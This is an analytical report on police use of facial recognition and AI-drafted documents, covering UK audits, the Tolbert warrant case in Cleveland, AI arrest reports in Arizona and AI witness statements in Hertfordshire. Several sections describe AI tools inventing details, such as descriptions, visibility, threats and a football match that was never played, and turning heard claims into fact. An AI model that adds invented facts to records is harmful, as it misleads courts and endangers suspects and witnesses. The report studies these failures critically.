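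Less experienced investigators are also more likely to ask for a search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, so frequent users of face matches tend to understand them less well than other officers do. Some of the images officers submit are blurred or show several faces, according to The Guardian, as cited in UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*.

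At about the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the database. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and they may not be typical. The findings are still worrying because respondents had access to the database and should know more about face searches than the investigators who receive the results.

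Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but inspectors also found that they generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the searches. Two forces each made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. HMICFRS had itself encouraged this growth, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported when forces were making about 250,000 searches a year.

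The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* describes a better example, a project in which staff who submit face searches also check the results against a range of other intelligence systems. This makes one person responsible for looking for corroboration, rather than relying on a new detective to remember to do it.

### A biased algorithm and a lower threshold

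The software behind the national database produces more false matches for black and Asian people than for white people. The National Physical Laboratory tested how often the software wrongly returns a match for someone who is not in the database. At a lower setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. For black women the figure was 9.9%.

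The police raised the match threshold after the problem came to light in 2024. This reduced both false and correct matches. In November 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, told chief constables about the change. Later that month the council lowered the threshold after operational officers complained.

A lower threshold leaves more false matches for the trained user and the investigator to catch. That can be reasonable if somebody catches them reliably, but many of these officers have had little recent training. The extra false matches also mainly affect black and Asian people. Inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Independent tests found no statistically significant bias in a new algorithm that the Home Office plans to make available in 2027, but a more accurate search will still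 sometimes return a lookalike.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. This was about a year after chief constables had received their letter, although the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police throughout. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on every force to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes.

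### Audits that many forces did not complete

A force may never count an arrest like Choudhury's as a facial recognition error if nobody recorded that the investigation began with a face search. Big Brother Watch says the inspectors found that forces were failing to record how they use the technology.

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its face search records. LBC gives the results for England and Wales:

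| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of territorial forces. Only 12 of them could therefore show that they had done the minimum.

An audit of one per cent of 300,000 searches would find few wrongful arrests, even if auditors completed all 3,000 checks. If 100 searches a year led to a wrongful arrest, the auditors would on average come across one of them, and they would recognise it only if the file showed what happened after the search. Forces would learn more by checking every case in which police arrested someone after a match and then released them without charge. Many of those people will be guilty, but nearly everyone wrongly arrested will be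 in that group or among the defendants whom courts later clear.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited whether five forces or pairs of forces handle personal data properly: South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. It made 107 recommendations and found that compliance was generally better for live than for retrospective facial recognition, according to its report *Facial recognition in policing*. This may be because live cameras attract more protests and court cases than detectives' searches, which the public doesn't see.

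Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance for its retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. Sign-off can't work unless staff know who is responsible for it. The forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

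### The sixteen recommendations

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. It recommended that, by 30 June 2027, every force should have a policy, the College of Policing should review training, and the relevant bodies should review the audit requirements. It also wants the Home Office to consider new legislation and to require a statutory code of practice. It wants better data on outcomes, independent oversight of all police facial recognition, and a national system with mandatory training to be in place by the end of 2027.

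Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that work was already under way. She repeated that matches are "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must do further checks before acting.

Training should help the officers who have never heard this rule. It will do less for those who know it but are busy, or who feel certain after looking at two similar faces. Bussa had a report with an instruction in capital letters to investigate further. None of the recommendations that HMICFRS and Biometric Update describe would require a supervisor to approve each arrest that follows a match, as two commanding officers must in Detroit.

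English forces make too many searches for two commanders to sign off on each one. But most searches don't end in an arrest, and a sergeant from outside the investigation could review the proposed arrests. The investigator would write down one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the match, and the sergeant would refuse the arrest if there was none, except in a real emergency. An investigator without such evidence could still invite the suspect to an interview.

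## A search warrant that rested on a face match in Cleveland

The magistrate who approved Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit knew about the face match, but not how poor the image was. In February 2024, a judge in Cleveland approved a search of a murder suspect's home without knowing that police had used facial recognition. Officers found a gun there, and Ohio's courts have since been deciding whether prosecutors may use it as evidence.

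### From the shooting to the search

Judge Deena Calabrese (2025) sets out the facts in *State v. Tolbert* for Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. On the evening of 14 February 2024, a man in dark Adidas clothes followed another man along East 152nd Street and shot him twice. The victim walked home and died there. Street cameras recorded the shooting and showed the gunman near number 403 before and after it. The footage was too unclear to identify the gunman, according to ACLU of Ohio's defence-side summary, *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

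Detectives began watching the building on live cameras. On 20 February they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk go to a nearby shop, and they collected the shop's footage. They sent stills to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, where police agencies pool intelligence. The centre ran them through Clearview AI, a program that compares a face with billions of photographs gathered from the internet. The ACLU of Ohio says the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives say they then learned that Tolbert was on parole at 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1.

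That day, Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant and a judge signed it. On 21 February officers searched the apartment, found a 9mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury indicted him on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

Clearview compared Tolbert with the man in the shop, whose picture the police obtained six days after the shooting. It did not compare him with the gunman. The case for searching Apartment 1 therefore had three links:

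1. The gunman was the man in the shop. Detectives inferred this from his build, hair, clothes and walk.
2. The man in the shop was Tolbert. The face search suggested this, and detectives then compared the stills with other pictures of him.
3. Tolbert lived in Apartment 1. Detectives relied on his parole address.

Even a perfect face match would have done nothing for the first link.

### What the judge could not see

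An American judge considering a search warrant relies on an affidavit, the officer's sworn written statement. The judge has to decide whether there is a "fair probability" that evidence will be in the place the police want to search. As with an English search warrant, the occupier isn't there to object. A judge with doubts can refuse to sign or ask the officer for more information, but something in the affidavit has to raise the doubt.

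Paragraph 20 covers the second and third links. In it, Legg wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect, and that this man was paroled to Apartment 1. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert, lists what Legg left out. The table compares Legg's wording with what the police had.

| What Legg wrote | What the police had |
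|---|---|
| "An identification" | A "likely match", based on "similar facial features" |
| The Fusion Center as its source | A Clearview AI face search run by the Fusion Center |
| One man | At least eight photographs, showing several people |
| "The recovered surveillance video" | Stills from the shop, not from the shooting |
| No warning | A notice that the results were only leads, which investigators had to verify independently |

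A judge who reads "identification" will probably imagine a witness who knew the man, or perhaps a fingerprint. The ACLU compares the affidavit to one in a Pennsylvania case, in which an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect when the witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the man he saw. A federal court found the officer's version misleading.

The affidavit did give the judge one reason to ask questions. In paragraph 14, the gunman starts running north on East 152nd Street after the shooting, and in paragraph 15 he runs south on it. Both may be true if he turned around, but Legg didn't explain. The judge could have called Legg in to clear this up and also asked how the Fusion Center knew who the man was.

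### The rule in *Franks v. Delaware*

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court set out when a defendant can challenge an affidavit as untrue. Courts presume that affidavits are valid, so the defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing to get a hearing. At the hearing, the defendant has to prove that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then sets the false statement aside. If what remains does not establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution cannot use the evidence from the search.

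Ohio courts count an omission as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. They define recklessness as having serious doubts about the truth of what one is swearing to.

On 9 January 2025, after a *Franks* hearing, Judge Richard McMonagle of the Cuyahoga County Court of Common Pleas (2025) excluded all the evidence from the search. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant. He said it would have raised "a red flag" if Legg had disclosed that the source itself admitted to being unreliable.

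The court of appeals reversed his order on 25 September 2025 but did not decide that the search was lawful. Calabrese found that the trial court had skipped both halves of the *Franks* test by not deciding whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough for probable cause. She sent the case back for those findings. The trial court evidently excluded the evidence again, because in April 2026 the ACLU asked the court of appeals to uphold a new suppression order. That second appeal appears undecided.

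*Franks* works well against officers who lie but poorly against officers who trust a computer too much. When Legg wrote the affidavit, he had a candidate who looked like the man in the shop and apparently lived in the building Legg was watching, so he may have had no doubt that he had the right man. The ACLU argues that he was at least reckless, because every page of the Clearview results carried a warning that they were only leads. The warning is weak evidence that he doubted Tolbert was the man in the shop, but fairly strong evidence that he knew "received an identification" overstated what the Fusion Center had told him.

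Ohio has a second rule that fits AI leads better. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), a suspect said he had looked up a victim's address in court records. A detective assumed he had done it online from his computer, presented this as fact, and got a warrant for the computer. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the evidence found on it had to be excluded because the judge who issued the warrant could not test the assumption. Under this rule, a hidden inference matters if it bears directly on the judge's decision and takes some complicated reasoning to reach. A face match seems to meet both conditions.

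According to the ACLU, a court must exclude the evidence if the officer hid the inference intentionally or with conscious indifference, even if the rest of the affidavit would have established probable cause. If the officer was negligent, the court replaces the inference with the facts behind it and decides again whether there is probable cause.

### Whether an accurate affidavit would have been enough

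If the court simply strikes out paragraph 20, the warrant may not stand, because the rest of the affidavit connects the suspect with 403 East 152nd Street, a three-storey building with several apartments, but does not say which one was his. Prosecutors argue that the front door he used opens only into Apartment 1. This would be a good answer if Legg had included it in the affidavit, but it appears in a police report dated the day after the judge signed the warrant.

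If the court instead corrected the paragraph, it might read: "A face search of stills from the shop returned at least eight photographs of several people. The Fusion Center considered Qeyeon Tolbert a likely match. He is paroled to Apartment 1 of the building we have been watching." Many judges would probably sign that, because if the program had picked out a stranger who looked like the man in the shop, it would be a remarkable coincidence for him to live in that building.

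The address is therefore corroboration, and the ACLU goes too far in claiming that the affidavit contained no independent confirmation. But the defence argued at the hearing that the report from Ohio's police database did not list Apartment 1 as Tolbert's parole address, and the trial court would have to settle that before relying on the address. The address also supports only the second and third links, and doesn't show that the man in the shop was the gunman.

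McMonagle complained that police had put in "a little poison" by mentioning parole. Legg could have avoided this by giving the address without explaining why the state had it on file.

Two other American cases show why corroboration matters. In Minnesota in 2024, a judge excluded a face match in a burglary case because the technology did not reliably produce accurate results. An analyst had picked the suspect from 20 booking photographs and had not kept the list. But the judge let the prosecution continue because an independent tip had also named the suspect.

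Alain Vizcay Osorio says there was no such tip in his case. He was jailed in Kentucky over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue in November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio still has to prove his claims. The ruling concerns an arrest; a search warrant also requires probable cause, but the police have to connect the evidence with a place.

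### A warning that discourages disclosure

The notice on Tolbert's search results told investigators to verify them. It also said the results were for internal use, officers should not share them outside their agency, and nobody could use them as admissible evidence in court or in "any court filing".

In its second order, the trial court treated a warrant application as a court filing, but the prosecution argues that it isn't one. Either way, the notice is badly designed, because an officer who takes it literally may use the lead but hide it from the judge, as happened here. The Fusion Center could instead require officers to attach the results to any application that relies on them, as Detroit now does for arrest warrants.

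*Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, lists facts whose omission might mislead a judge, including the use of facial recognition, the existence of a candidate list, the program's matching threshold and known error rates, and the poor quality of an image. Some of these are more useful than others, since a judge can immediately understand "eight photographs of several people" but could do little with a similarity score alone.

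Resch also warns that programs that draft police reports can make these steps harder to tell apart. If an officer copied such a draft into an affidavit, "likely match" could become "identification" without anyone intending to mislead the judge, which would make it very hard to challenge the warrant under *Franks*.

### Three minutes for a warrant

Full disclosure helps only if the judge reads it. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest quantitative study of American warrants so far, analysed over 33,000 applications that Utah police filed electronically over three years. The researchers had the full text of each affidavit and timestamps showing when judges reviewed the applications and for how long.

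Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications, and over 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes. In one case in ten, a judge opened, reviewed and approved the warrant within 60 seconds. After accounting for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or had not read them in full. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some in which the review had clearly failed.

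The sixteen paragraphs of Legg's affidavit that Calabrese reproduces run to about 560 words, and the full affidavit was longer, since the opinion omits the opening paragraphs. A judge who took three minutes over those sixteen paragraphs would read about 190 words a minute, which is comfortable. A judge who approved them in 60 seconds would have to read more than twice as fast as the usual adult speed of about 240 words a minute, with no time left to think. At the usual speed, a judge would spend about eleven seconds on paragraph 20, which has 44 words.

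A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that judges are careless. Police may be applying only when they have a good case, and officers who know what judges expect will write affidavits that pass. Nearly 7% of applications also failed at the first attempt. Most of those succeeded later, but the approval rate can't show whether the police had found better evidence or just improved the wording.

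The timestamps are imperfect too. A judge who opens an application and then takes a phone call will appear to have read it slowly, while one who has already discussed the case with the officer may need less time to read it. A short, routine application may reasonably take only a minute. The data also cover only one state, Utah, though its judges don't seem unusually hasty. A 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

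Judges have so little time that they are unlikely to notice a face match hidden in the application. It would be more reliable to have the officer state, in a box at the top of the form, whether software suggested the suspect, the address or anything else in the application. A false answer would also be easier to challenge under *Franks* than a vague phrase in paragraph 20.

### What a judge could ask

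The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, has produced a bench card, a short guide for judges to use while they work. NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* presents the card as help for judges who must decide quickly, often after hearing from only one side, and names facial recognition as a kind of tool that calls for closer scrutiny. The card is also meant for police and prosecutors, so that they know what judges will expect from them.

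The card covers the source, reliability and sufficiency of the information in an application. In Tolbert's case, a judge could have turned these into three short questions:

- Source: who or what at the Fusion Center made the identification, and from which video?
- Reliability: how clear was the image, and did the search also return other people?
- Sufficiency: without the face match, what connects this man with the shooting, and what connects him with Apartment 1?

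The last question is probably the most useful, because a judge can ask it without knowing anything about facial recognition. To answer it, Legg would have had to explain the comparison of clothes and walk, and the judge might have learned about the front door before signing.

But a judge reading paragraph 20 would have had no reason to consult a card about AI. Judges would need to ask every applicant whether software had supplied a lead, even when the affidavit seems ordinary. This would add a few seconds to each review.

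### Searches that find nothing

Tolbert could challenge the warrant because officers found a gun in the search, and prosecutors charged him and eventually told his lawyers about the face search. If the officers had found nothing, there would have been no evidence to exclude and probably no hearing.

People whose home the police search by mistake may never learn that a face match led officers there. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that police and prosecutors routinely failed to tell even defendants about the face recognition software.

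An innocent household can sue, but that is difficult even when it knows why the police came. Law360's *SWAT Search Of Innocent Family's Home Legal, 8th Circ. Says* describes a Missouri case where detectives were looking for violent carjackers. Apple's tracking app showed AirPods from the stolen vehicle at a family's address, but they were in the street outside. Officers broke down the door, pointed weapons at the parents and five children, and ransacked the house.

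A federal appeals court ruled against the family, holding that the statements in an affidavit must be truthful but need not be correct. The same reasoning would probably protect an officer who accurately describes a face match that turns out to identify the wrong man. This is fair to the officer, since probable cause allows for honest mistakes, but it leaves the family with the damage and gives the police little reason to record the error.

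Wrongful arrests are more likely to become public than wrongful searches, because someone who was arrested has a strong reason to sue, while a family left with a broken door and no criminal charge has much less to gain. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) describes one such lawsuit. The woman, who spent six months in jail, alleges that police in North Dakota treated a face match as probable cause without corroboration.

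As a result, judges who hear motions to exclude evidence mostly see searches that found something, which can make the leads behind them look more reliable than they are. Courts could correct this with little extra work. American officers normally have to give the court a list of what they seized. If warrant applications also had to state whether software had supplied a lead, a clerk could count how often searches with such leads found nothing and compare that rate with the rate for other searches involving the same kinds of crime.

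## Arrest reports and witness statements drafted by AI

The judge in Cleveland approved a search without knowing that software had suggested the suspect. In autumn 2026, police in Maricopa County, Arizona, disclosed to a court commissioner that AI had helped write the papers in front of him, and he released a drink-driving suspect for that reason. In another case he found probable cause on some of the charges but gave the AI-assisted narrative only limited weight.

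In the United States, an officer who makes an arrest without a warrant writes a short narrative of the grounds, and a judge or commissioner must normally rule on it within 48 hours. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and also shapes plea bargains and trials. An officer who signs an AI draft takes responsibility for it, but the signature doesn't show that the officer checked the draft against any other source.

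### Two arrests in Maricopa County

Shortly after midnight on 29 October 2026, a state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix for allegedly driving over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone. According to the television station ABC15, the trooper reported smelling alcohol on Quidera's breath and seeing red, watery eyes, open containers in the car, and all six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test.

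The trooper's statement ended with a notice that the report "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel objected that the papers didn't include that account. Without it he couldn't tell which allegations AI had written, so he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that his order left prosecutors free to continue. Prosecutors charged Quidera, who then missed his arraignment on 12 November, according to local reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

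On the day of that arraignment, police in nearby Gilbert arrested a woman whose relatives said she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, because the papers did not show that the alleged victim had reasonably feared imminent injury. The narrative recorded no specific threats or movement towards the victim. AI was not a reason for that finding, and he found probable cause for the two misdemeanours, though he added that "the weight of evidence is limited", as ABC15 reported from the court order.

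| | Quidera | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Truleo | Axon's Draft One |
| Officer's disclosure | AI assisted; the facts come solely from the officer's account | Draft One generated the report; the officer reviewed it in detail, made any necessary edits and believes it matches their recollection |
| Finding | Unable to determine probable cause | Probable cause for the misdemeanours only |
| Fenzel's concern about AI | The officer's original account was missing | Little information on how much AI had contributed |

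The Gilbert officer affirmed having reviewed the draft, but the trooper's notice included no such statement. This may explain why Fenzel accepted one narrative and not the other, although he gave much the same reason for doubting both. "Limited weight" is also an awkward finding, since a commissioner has to decide whether there is probable cause.

Fenzel's position in the Quidera case has considerable merit. A commissioner at a first hearing has no defence evidence to compare with the police account, so he needs to know where that account came from. But it's hard to believe that Truleo invented the speeding, the open containers and the eye test, and a phone call to the trooper might have settled whether it did.

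The commissioner's approach also penalises honesty, because a trooper who used the same program but deleted the notice would probably have got a finding of probable cause. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising the issue, so for now the result seems to depend on which commissioner hears the case.

The county's prosecutors had begun to look for better wording two days before the Gilbert arrest. Their police liaison, Tom Van Dorn, sent police forces a draft declaration stating that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. Officers who had typed a full account and asked a program to tidy it could honestly sign this, but those who used Draft One could not, because that program writes the first version.

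### How a recording becomes a report

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, launched Draft One in April 2024. The process combines the steps in Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers based on Ferguson's article, with those described by Duffy and Williams (2025), in *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports*:

1. The officer's body camera records the incident, and software turns the sound into text within minutes.
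2. The officer chooses the type of crime from 12 categories, its severity, and whether there was an arrest.
3. The program writes a narrative, which begins to appear within seconds.
4. The officer fills in or deletes the blanks that the program has left in brackets, and corrects anything else that is wrong.
5. The officer signs the report.

In Gilbert, a supervisor must then approve the report "for content and accuracy".

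*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) describes a version of Truleo that turns an officer's voicemail, rather than body camera footage, into a report. If the Arizona trooper used that version, Fenzel could have solved his problem by asking for the voicemail. The equivalent for Draft One is the transcript of the body camera recording, which may be long and confusing.

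Draft One uses only the audio from a recording. Lauer (2025) reports in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* that companies selling such tools have said programs that use the images aren't yet good enough. Much of the evidence in a drink-driving stop, such as the smell of alcohol or the colour of the driver's eyes, is therefore missing from the draft unless somebody mentioned it aloud, and the officer has to add it.

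An AI-drafted report can also present a claim heard on a recording as fact. Criminal Legal News' *AI Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* gives the example of an officer who shouts that a suspect has a gun. The draft might correctly record that the officer shouted this, or it might state as fact that the suspect had a gun. The two sentences look similar, so a tired officer could easily miss the difference, and a defendant could go to prison because of it.

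Another risk is that the program may produce a story in which the arrest makes sense, because it is given the offence and the arrest before it writes anything. Ferguson discusses this as "legal gap-filling". Officers who write their own reports also know the outcome and may do the same. The Gilbert narrative is slight evidence against this concern, because it included the two facts that most undermined the felony charge.

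Axon intends the bracketed blanks to make officers read the draft. The blanks do require the officer to edit it, but only where the program detected missing information. If the program has invented a detail, the sentence looks complete and has no brackets. The officer can also delete a blank without looking anything up.

A supervisor's approval adds less assurance than it may seem to, because the supervisor wasn't at the scene and can confirm the facts only by watching the recording or asking the officer. Supervisors can more easily notice that a report lacks something the charge requires, such as the fear of imminent injury in the Gilbert case. The general order requires their approval for police reports, but it isn't clear whether a supervisor saw the shorter statement that went to Fenzel.

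### What California and Utah require

Two American states, Utah and California, have laws on these reports. Senator Stephanie Pitcher, a former prosecutor who sponsored Utah's law, knew of several agencies in the state that used Draft One, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). The table compares her bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with section 13663 of California's Penal Code, as published by FindLaw.

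| | California (SB 524) | Utah (SB 180) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Documents | Official police reports | Police reports and other law enforcement records |
| Disclosure | The name of every AI program used, and a fixed sentence | A disclaimer that the document contains AI-generated content |
| What the officer vouches for | That he or she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct | That he or she read and reviewed the document for accuracy |
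| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No duty to keep it |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage it used | None |

California requires a fixed disclosure: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." That wording would not have settled Fenzel's question, because it covers both a report written entirely by AI and one in which AI rewrote a paragraph. Utah's disclaimer has the same weakness, so a police force could comply with either law and still leave a commissioner unable to tell what the officer had contributed.

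Under California's law, anyone who obtains the first draft can later compare it with the signed report to see what the officer added, removed or left alone. The law defines the first draft as the version produced solely by AI, and it covers programs that work from dictation as well as camera recordings. But it doesn't require the police to give the draft to the commissioner, who would have to know to ask for it and then wait.

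California also provides that a draft isn't an officer's statement. This is sensible, since an officer who deletes a sentence the software invented has done the job properly, and a lawyer shouldn't be able to present that sentence as something the officer once claimed. The draft can still matter to the defence, which would want to know why an officer removed something the software had recorded that helped the defendant.

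Officers in California promise that the facts in the report are true, which is a stronger commitment than in Utah, where they promise that they have read and reviewed it. Neither law requires officers to watch the recording or requires any record of how they reviewed the report.

Some prosecutors have refused AI-drafted reports. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept them because officers might overlook fabricated details. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a moratorium imposed by Connecticut's prosecutors. Under these bans, prosecutors don't have to judge how carefully officers check AI drafts, but they still rely on officers to admit that they used AI.

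### Chatbots in police files

Report-writing tools made for the police start from a recording of the incident, but some officers have used general chatbots with much less information. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body camera footage that showed an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asking it to write a narrative for a use-of-force report. She wrote in a footnote to her opinion that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

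She was careful to write "may". Her opinion identified differences between the agents' reports and the footage, but agents can write inaccurate reports without ChatGPT. The footnote also doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court later vacated the injunction in the case because the dispute had become moot.

A use-of-force report is about the worst document to produce this way, because American courts judge force largely by what the officer reasonably perceived at the time. ChatGPT had no access to the agent's perceptions beyond that one sentence, so any account it gave of them had to be guesswork. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that using ChatGPT like this amounted to "begging it to make up facts".

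West Midlands Police had a similar problem when it used information from Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match against Aston Villa in November 2025. According to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match that was never played. The mistake reached an intelligence dossier, although anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found it in a minute. An invented remark in a witness statement would have been far harder to find.

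The Derbyshire case is more serious, but so far consists of allegations. The force has suspended a detective who is under criminal investigation over claims of instructing a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Nobody has been charged, and several rape convictions are under review. If the allegations are true, a rule requiring officers to check AI drafts would not have helped, because the officer checking the text would have been the one who wanted it to mislead. Only someone else with access to the original evidence could have caught the problem.

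By June 2026, several forces in England and Wales had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed the tools. Alex Murray, who heads the new national centre Police.AI, said he had intervened in some cases to stop this. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, an IBTimes UK article relaying a Financial Times report, describes an order to forces across the country, but Murray's words suggest a pause on only particular uses.

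Murray said the technology had to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". This is a strange standard for software, because juries apply it to a whole case. Even if a program gets 99 sentences in 100 right, which might seem to meet the standard, a long statement would probably still contain an error. A force needs to know how often its tool invents or omits something, and how many of those mistakes its officers find.

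He also said that every force had a policy on Copilot that told staff to check everything it produced. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University who wrote the Police Professional article, argues that someone who reads the output and thinks it looks reasonable provides much less protection than someone who compares it with the underlying evidence. A policy of checking everything could mean either. The difference will soon matter on a larger scale, because Police.AI is starting pilots of tools that prepare and check case files, and plans a national rollout in 2027.

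### AI-drafted witness statements in Hertfordshire

In England and Wales, two people vouch for an AI-drafted witness statement. The police officer who interviewed the witness edits the draft, and the witness reads and signs it. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried this with domestic abuse victims interviewed by video. A program called ADA transcribed each interview and wrote a statement on the standard form, the MG11, usually in two or three minutes.

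Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, of the Open University, evaluated the first version of ADA. They interviewed officers and compared 14 statements by AI with eight by humans:

| Average per statement | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.86 | 8.75 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 |

The AI wrote shorter sentences with fewer than half as many grammar errors, but its statements were harder to read because it used longer words. The longer words matter more here than in most documents because a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. One officer noticed that ADA had used the word "insidious", which the victim had not said. A barrister could use a word like that to suggest that the police had supplied the witness's whole story.

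The trial's error log contained worse problems. ADA described a woman "of average height and brown hair" when the witness had given no description, and added a time to a threat when nobody had mentioned one. It also wrote that the weather had been clear and that there were "no obstructions to my view". English courts consider visibility when deciding how far to trust an identification, so the invented details would make a witness seem more reliable. Officers also expect to see such details in a statement, which makes the errors easy to miss.

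In one disguised example, an officer wrote that a man put his hands around the witness's neck but "didn't squeeze", while ADA's version described an attempt to strangle her. The officer also wrote that the man knocked her phone out of her hand, whereas ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected her emergency call. The officer's version may be wrong in either case, and only the recording of the interview could settle it. But differences this large could affect which offence a prosecutor chooses.

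*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that an invented detail might make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or might spoil a strong one if the defence finds the addition and uses it to cast doubt on everything else the witness said. So even a police force that cares only about convictions has a good reason to check for invented details.

One of the Hertfordshire officers argued that a statement should never misrepresent the witness, because the officer reads it and then the witness reads it in full. The witness knows what happened and may spot an invented threat that an officer would miss. An arrest report lacks this safeguard because the suspect has no say in the draft.

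But the victim and the officer aren't in a good position to correct each other. A victim who has just described being assaulted may be exhausted, and may assume that the officer's formal wording has some legal purpose. The officer may assume that the victim would object to anything wrong. The victim also takes a risk by signing, because an English witness statement normally includes a declaration that the signer can be prosecuted for knowingly including something false. An honest victim who overlooks a mistake hasn't committed a crime, but will still have to explain it in court.

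The evaluation was small. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird used test transcripts and closed cases, and the project was paused during their research. The developers had already fixed many of the early errors, and a second version was ready for trials. The evaluation's most lasting finding is probably that the errors changed as the tool improved. The random words it produced in the first weeks were easy to spot, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought the greatest remaining danger was subtle errors and omissions that officers would miss under time pressure.

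### Whether a signature makes officers check

The strongest case for relying on signatures is that officers have a lot to lose. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told a 2026 conference that an officer who signs a false report may have to answer for it in court and could lose the ability to testify, which can end a career. The officer is also the person best able to correct the draft because, unlike an analyst comparing two photographs or a magistrate reading an application, the officer was at the scene.

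An officer can also check the draft against the video. Arizona's Department of Public Safety, which employs the trooper who arrested Quidera, requires this. A lawyer for the department told Pereira and Watts that troopers must compare each draft with body camera footage and other evidence, verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors before a supervisor reviews it. A trooper who did all this would provide a better safeguard than either state law requires. But the notice on Quidera's report would have been the same whether or not the trooper followed the policy.

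The threat to an officer's career deters mistakes only if somebody is likely to find them. Truleo claimed in a press release that most American police forces review less than 1% of their body camera footage. It was selling software to review the rest, so it had an interest in a low figure, but nobody could watch all that video. Ferguson expects AI reports to matter most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation. In those cases the defendant may well plead guilty before anyone compares the report with the recording.

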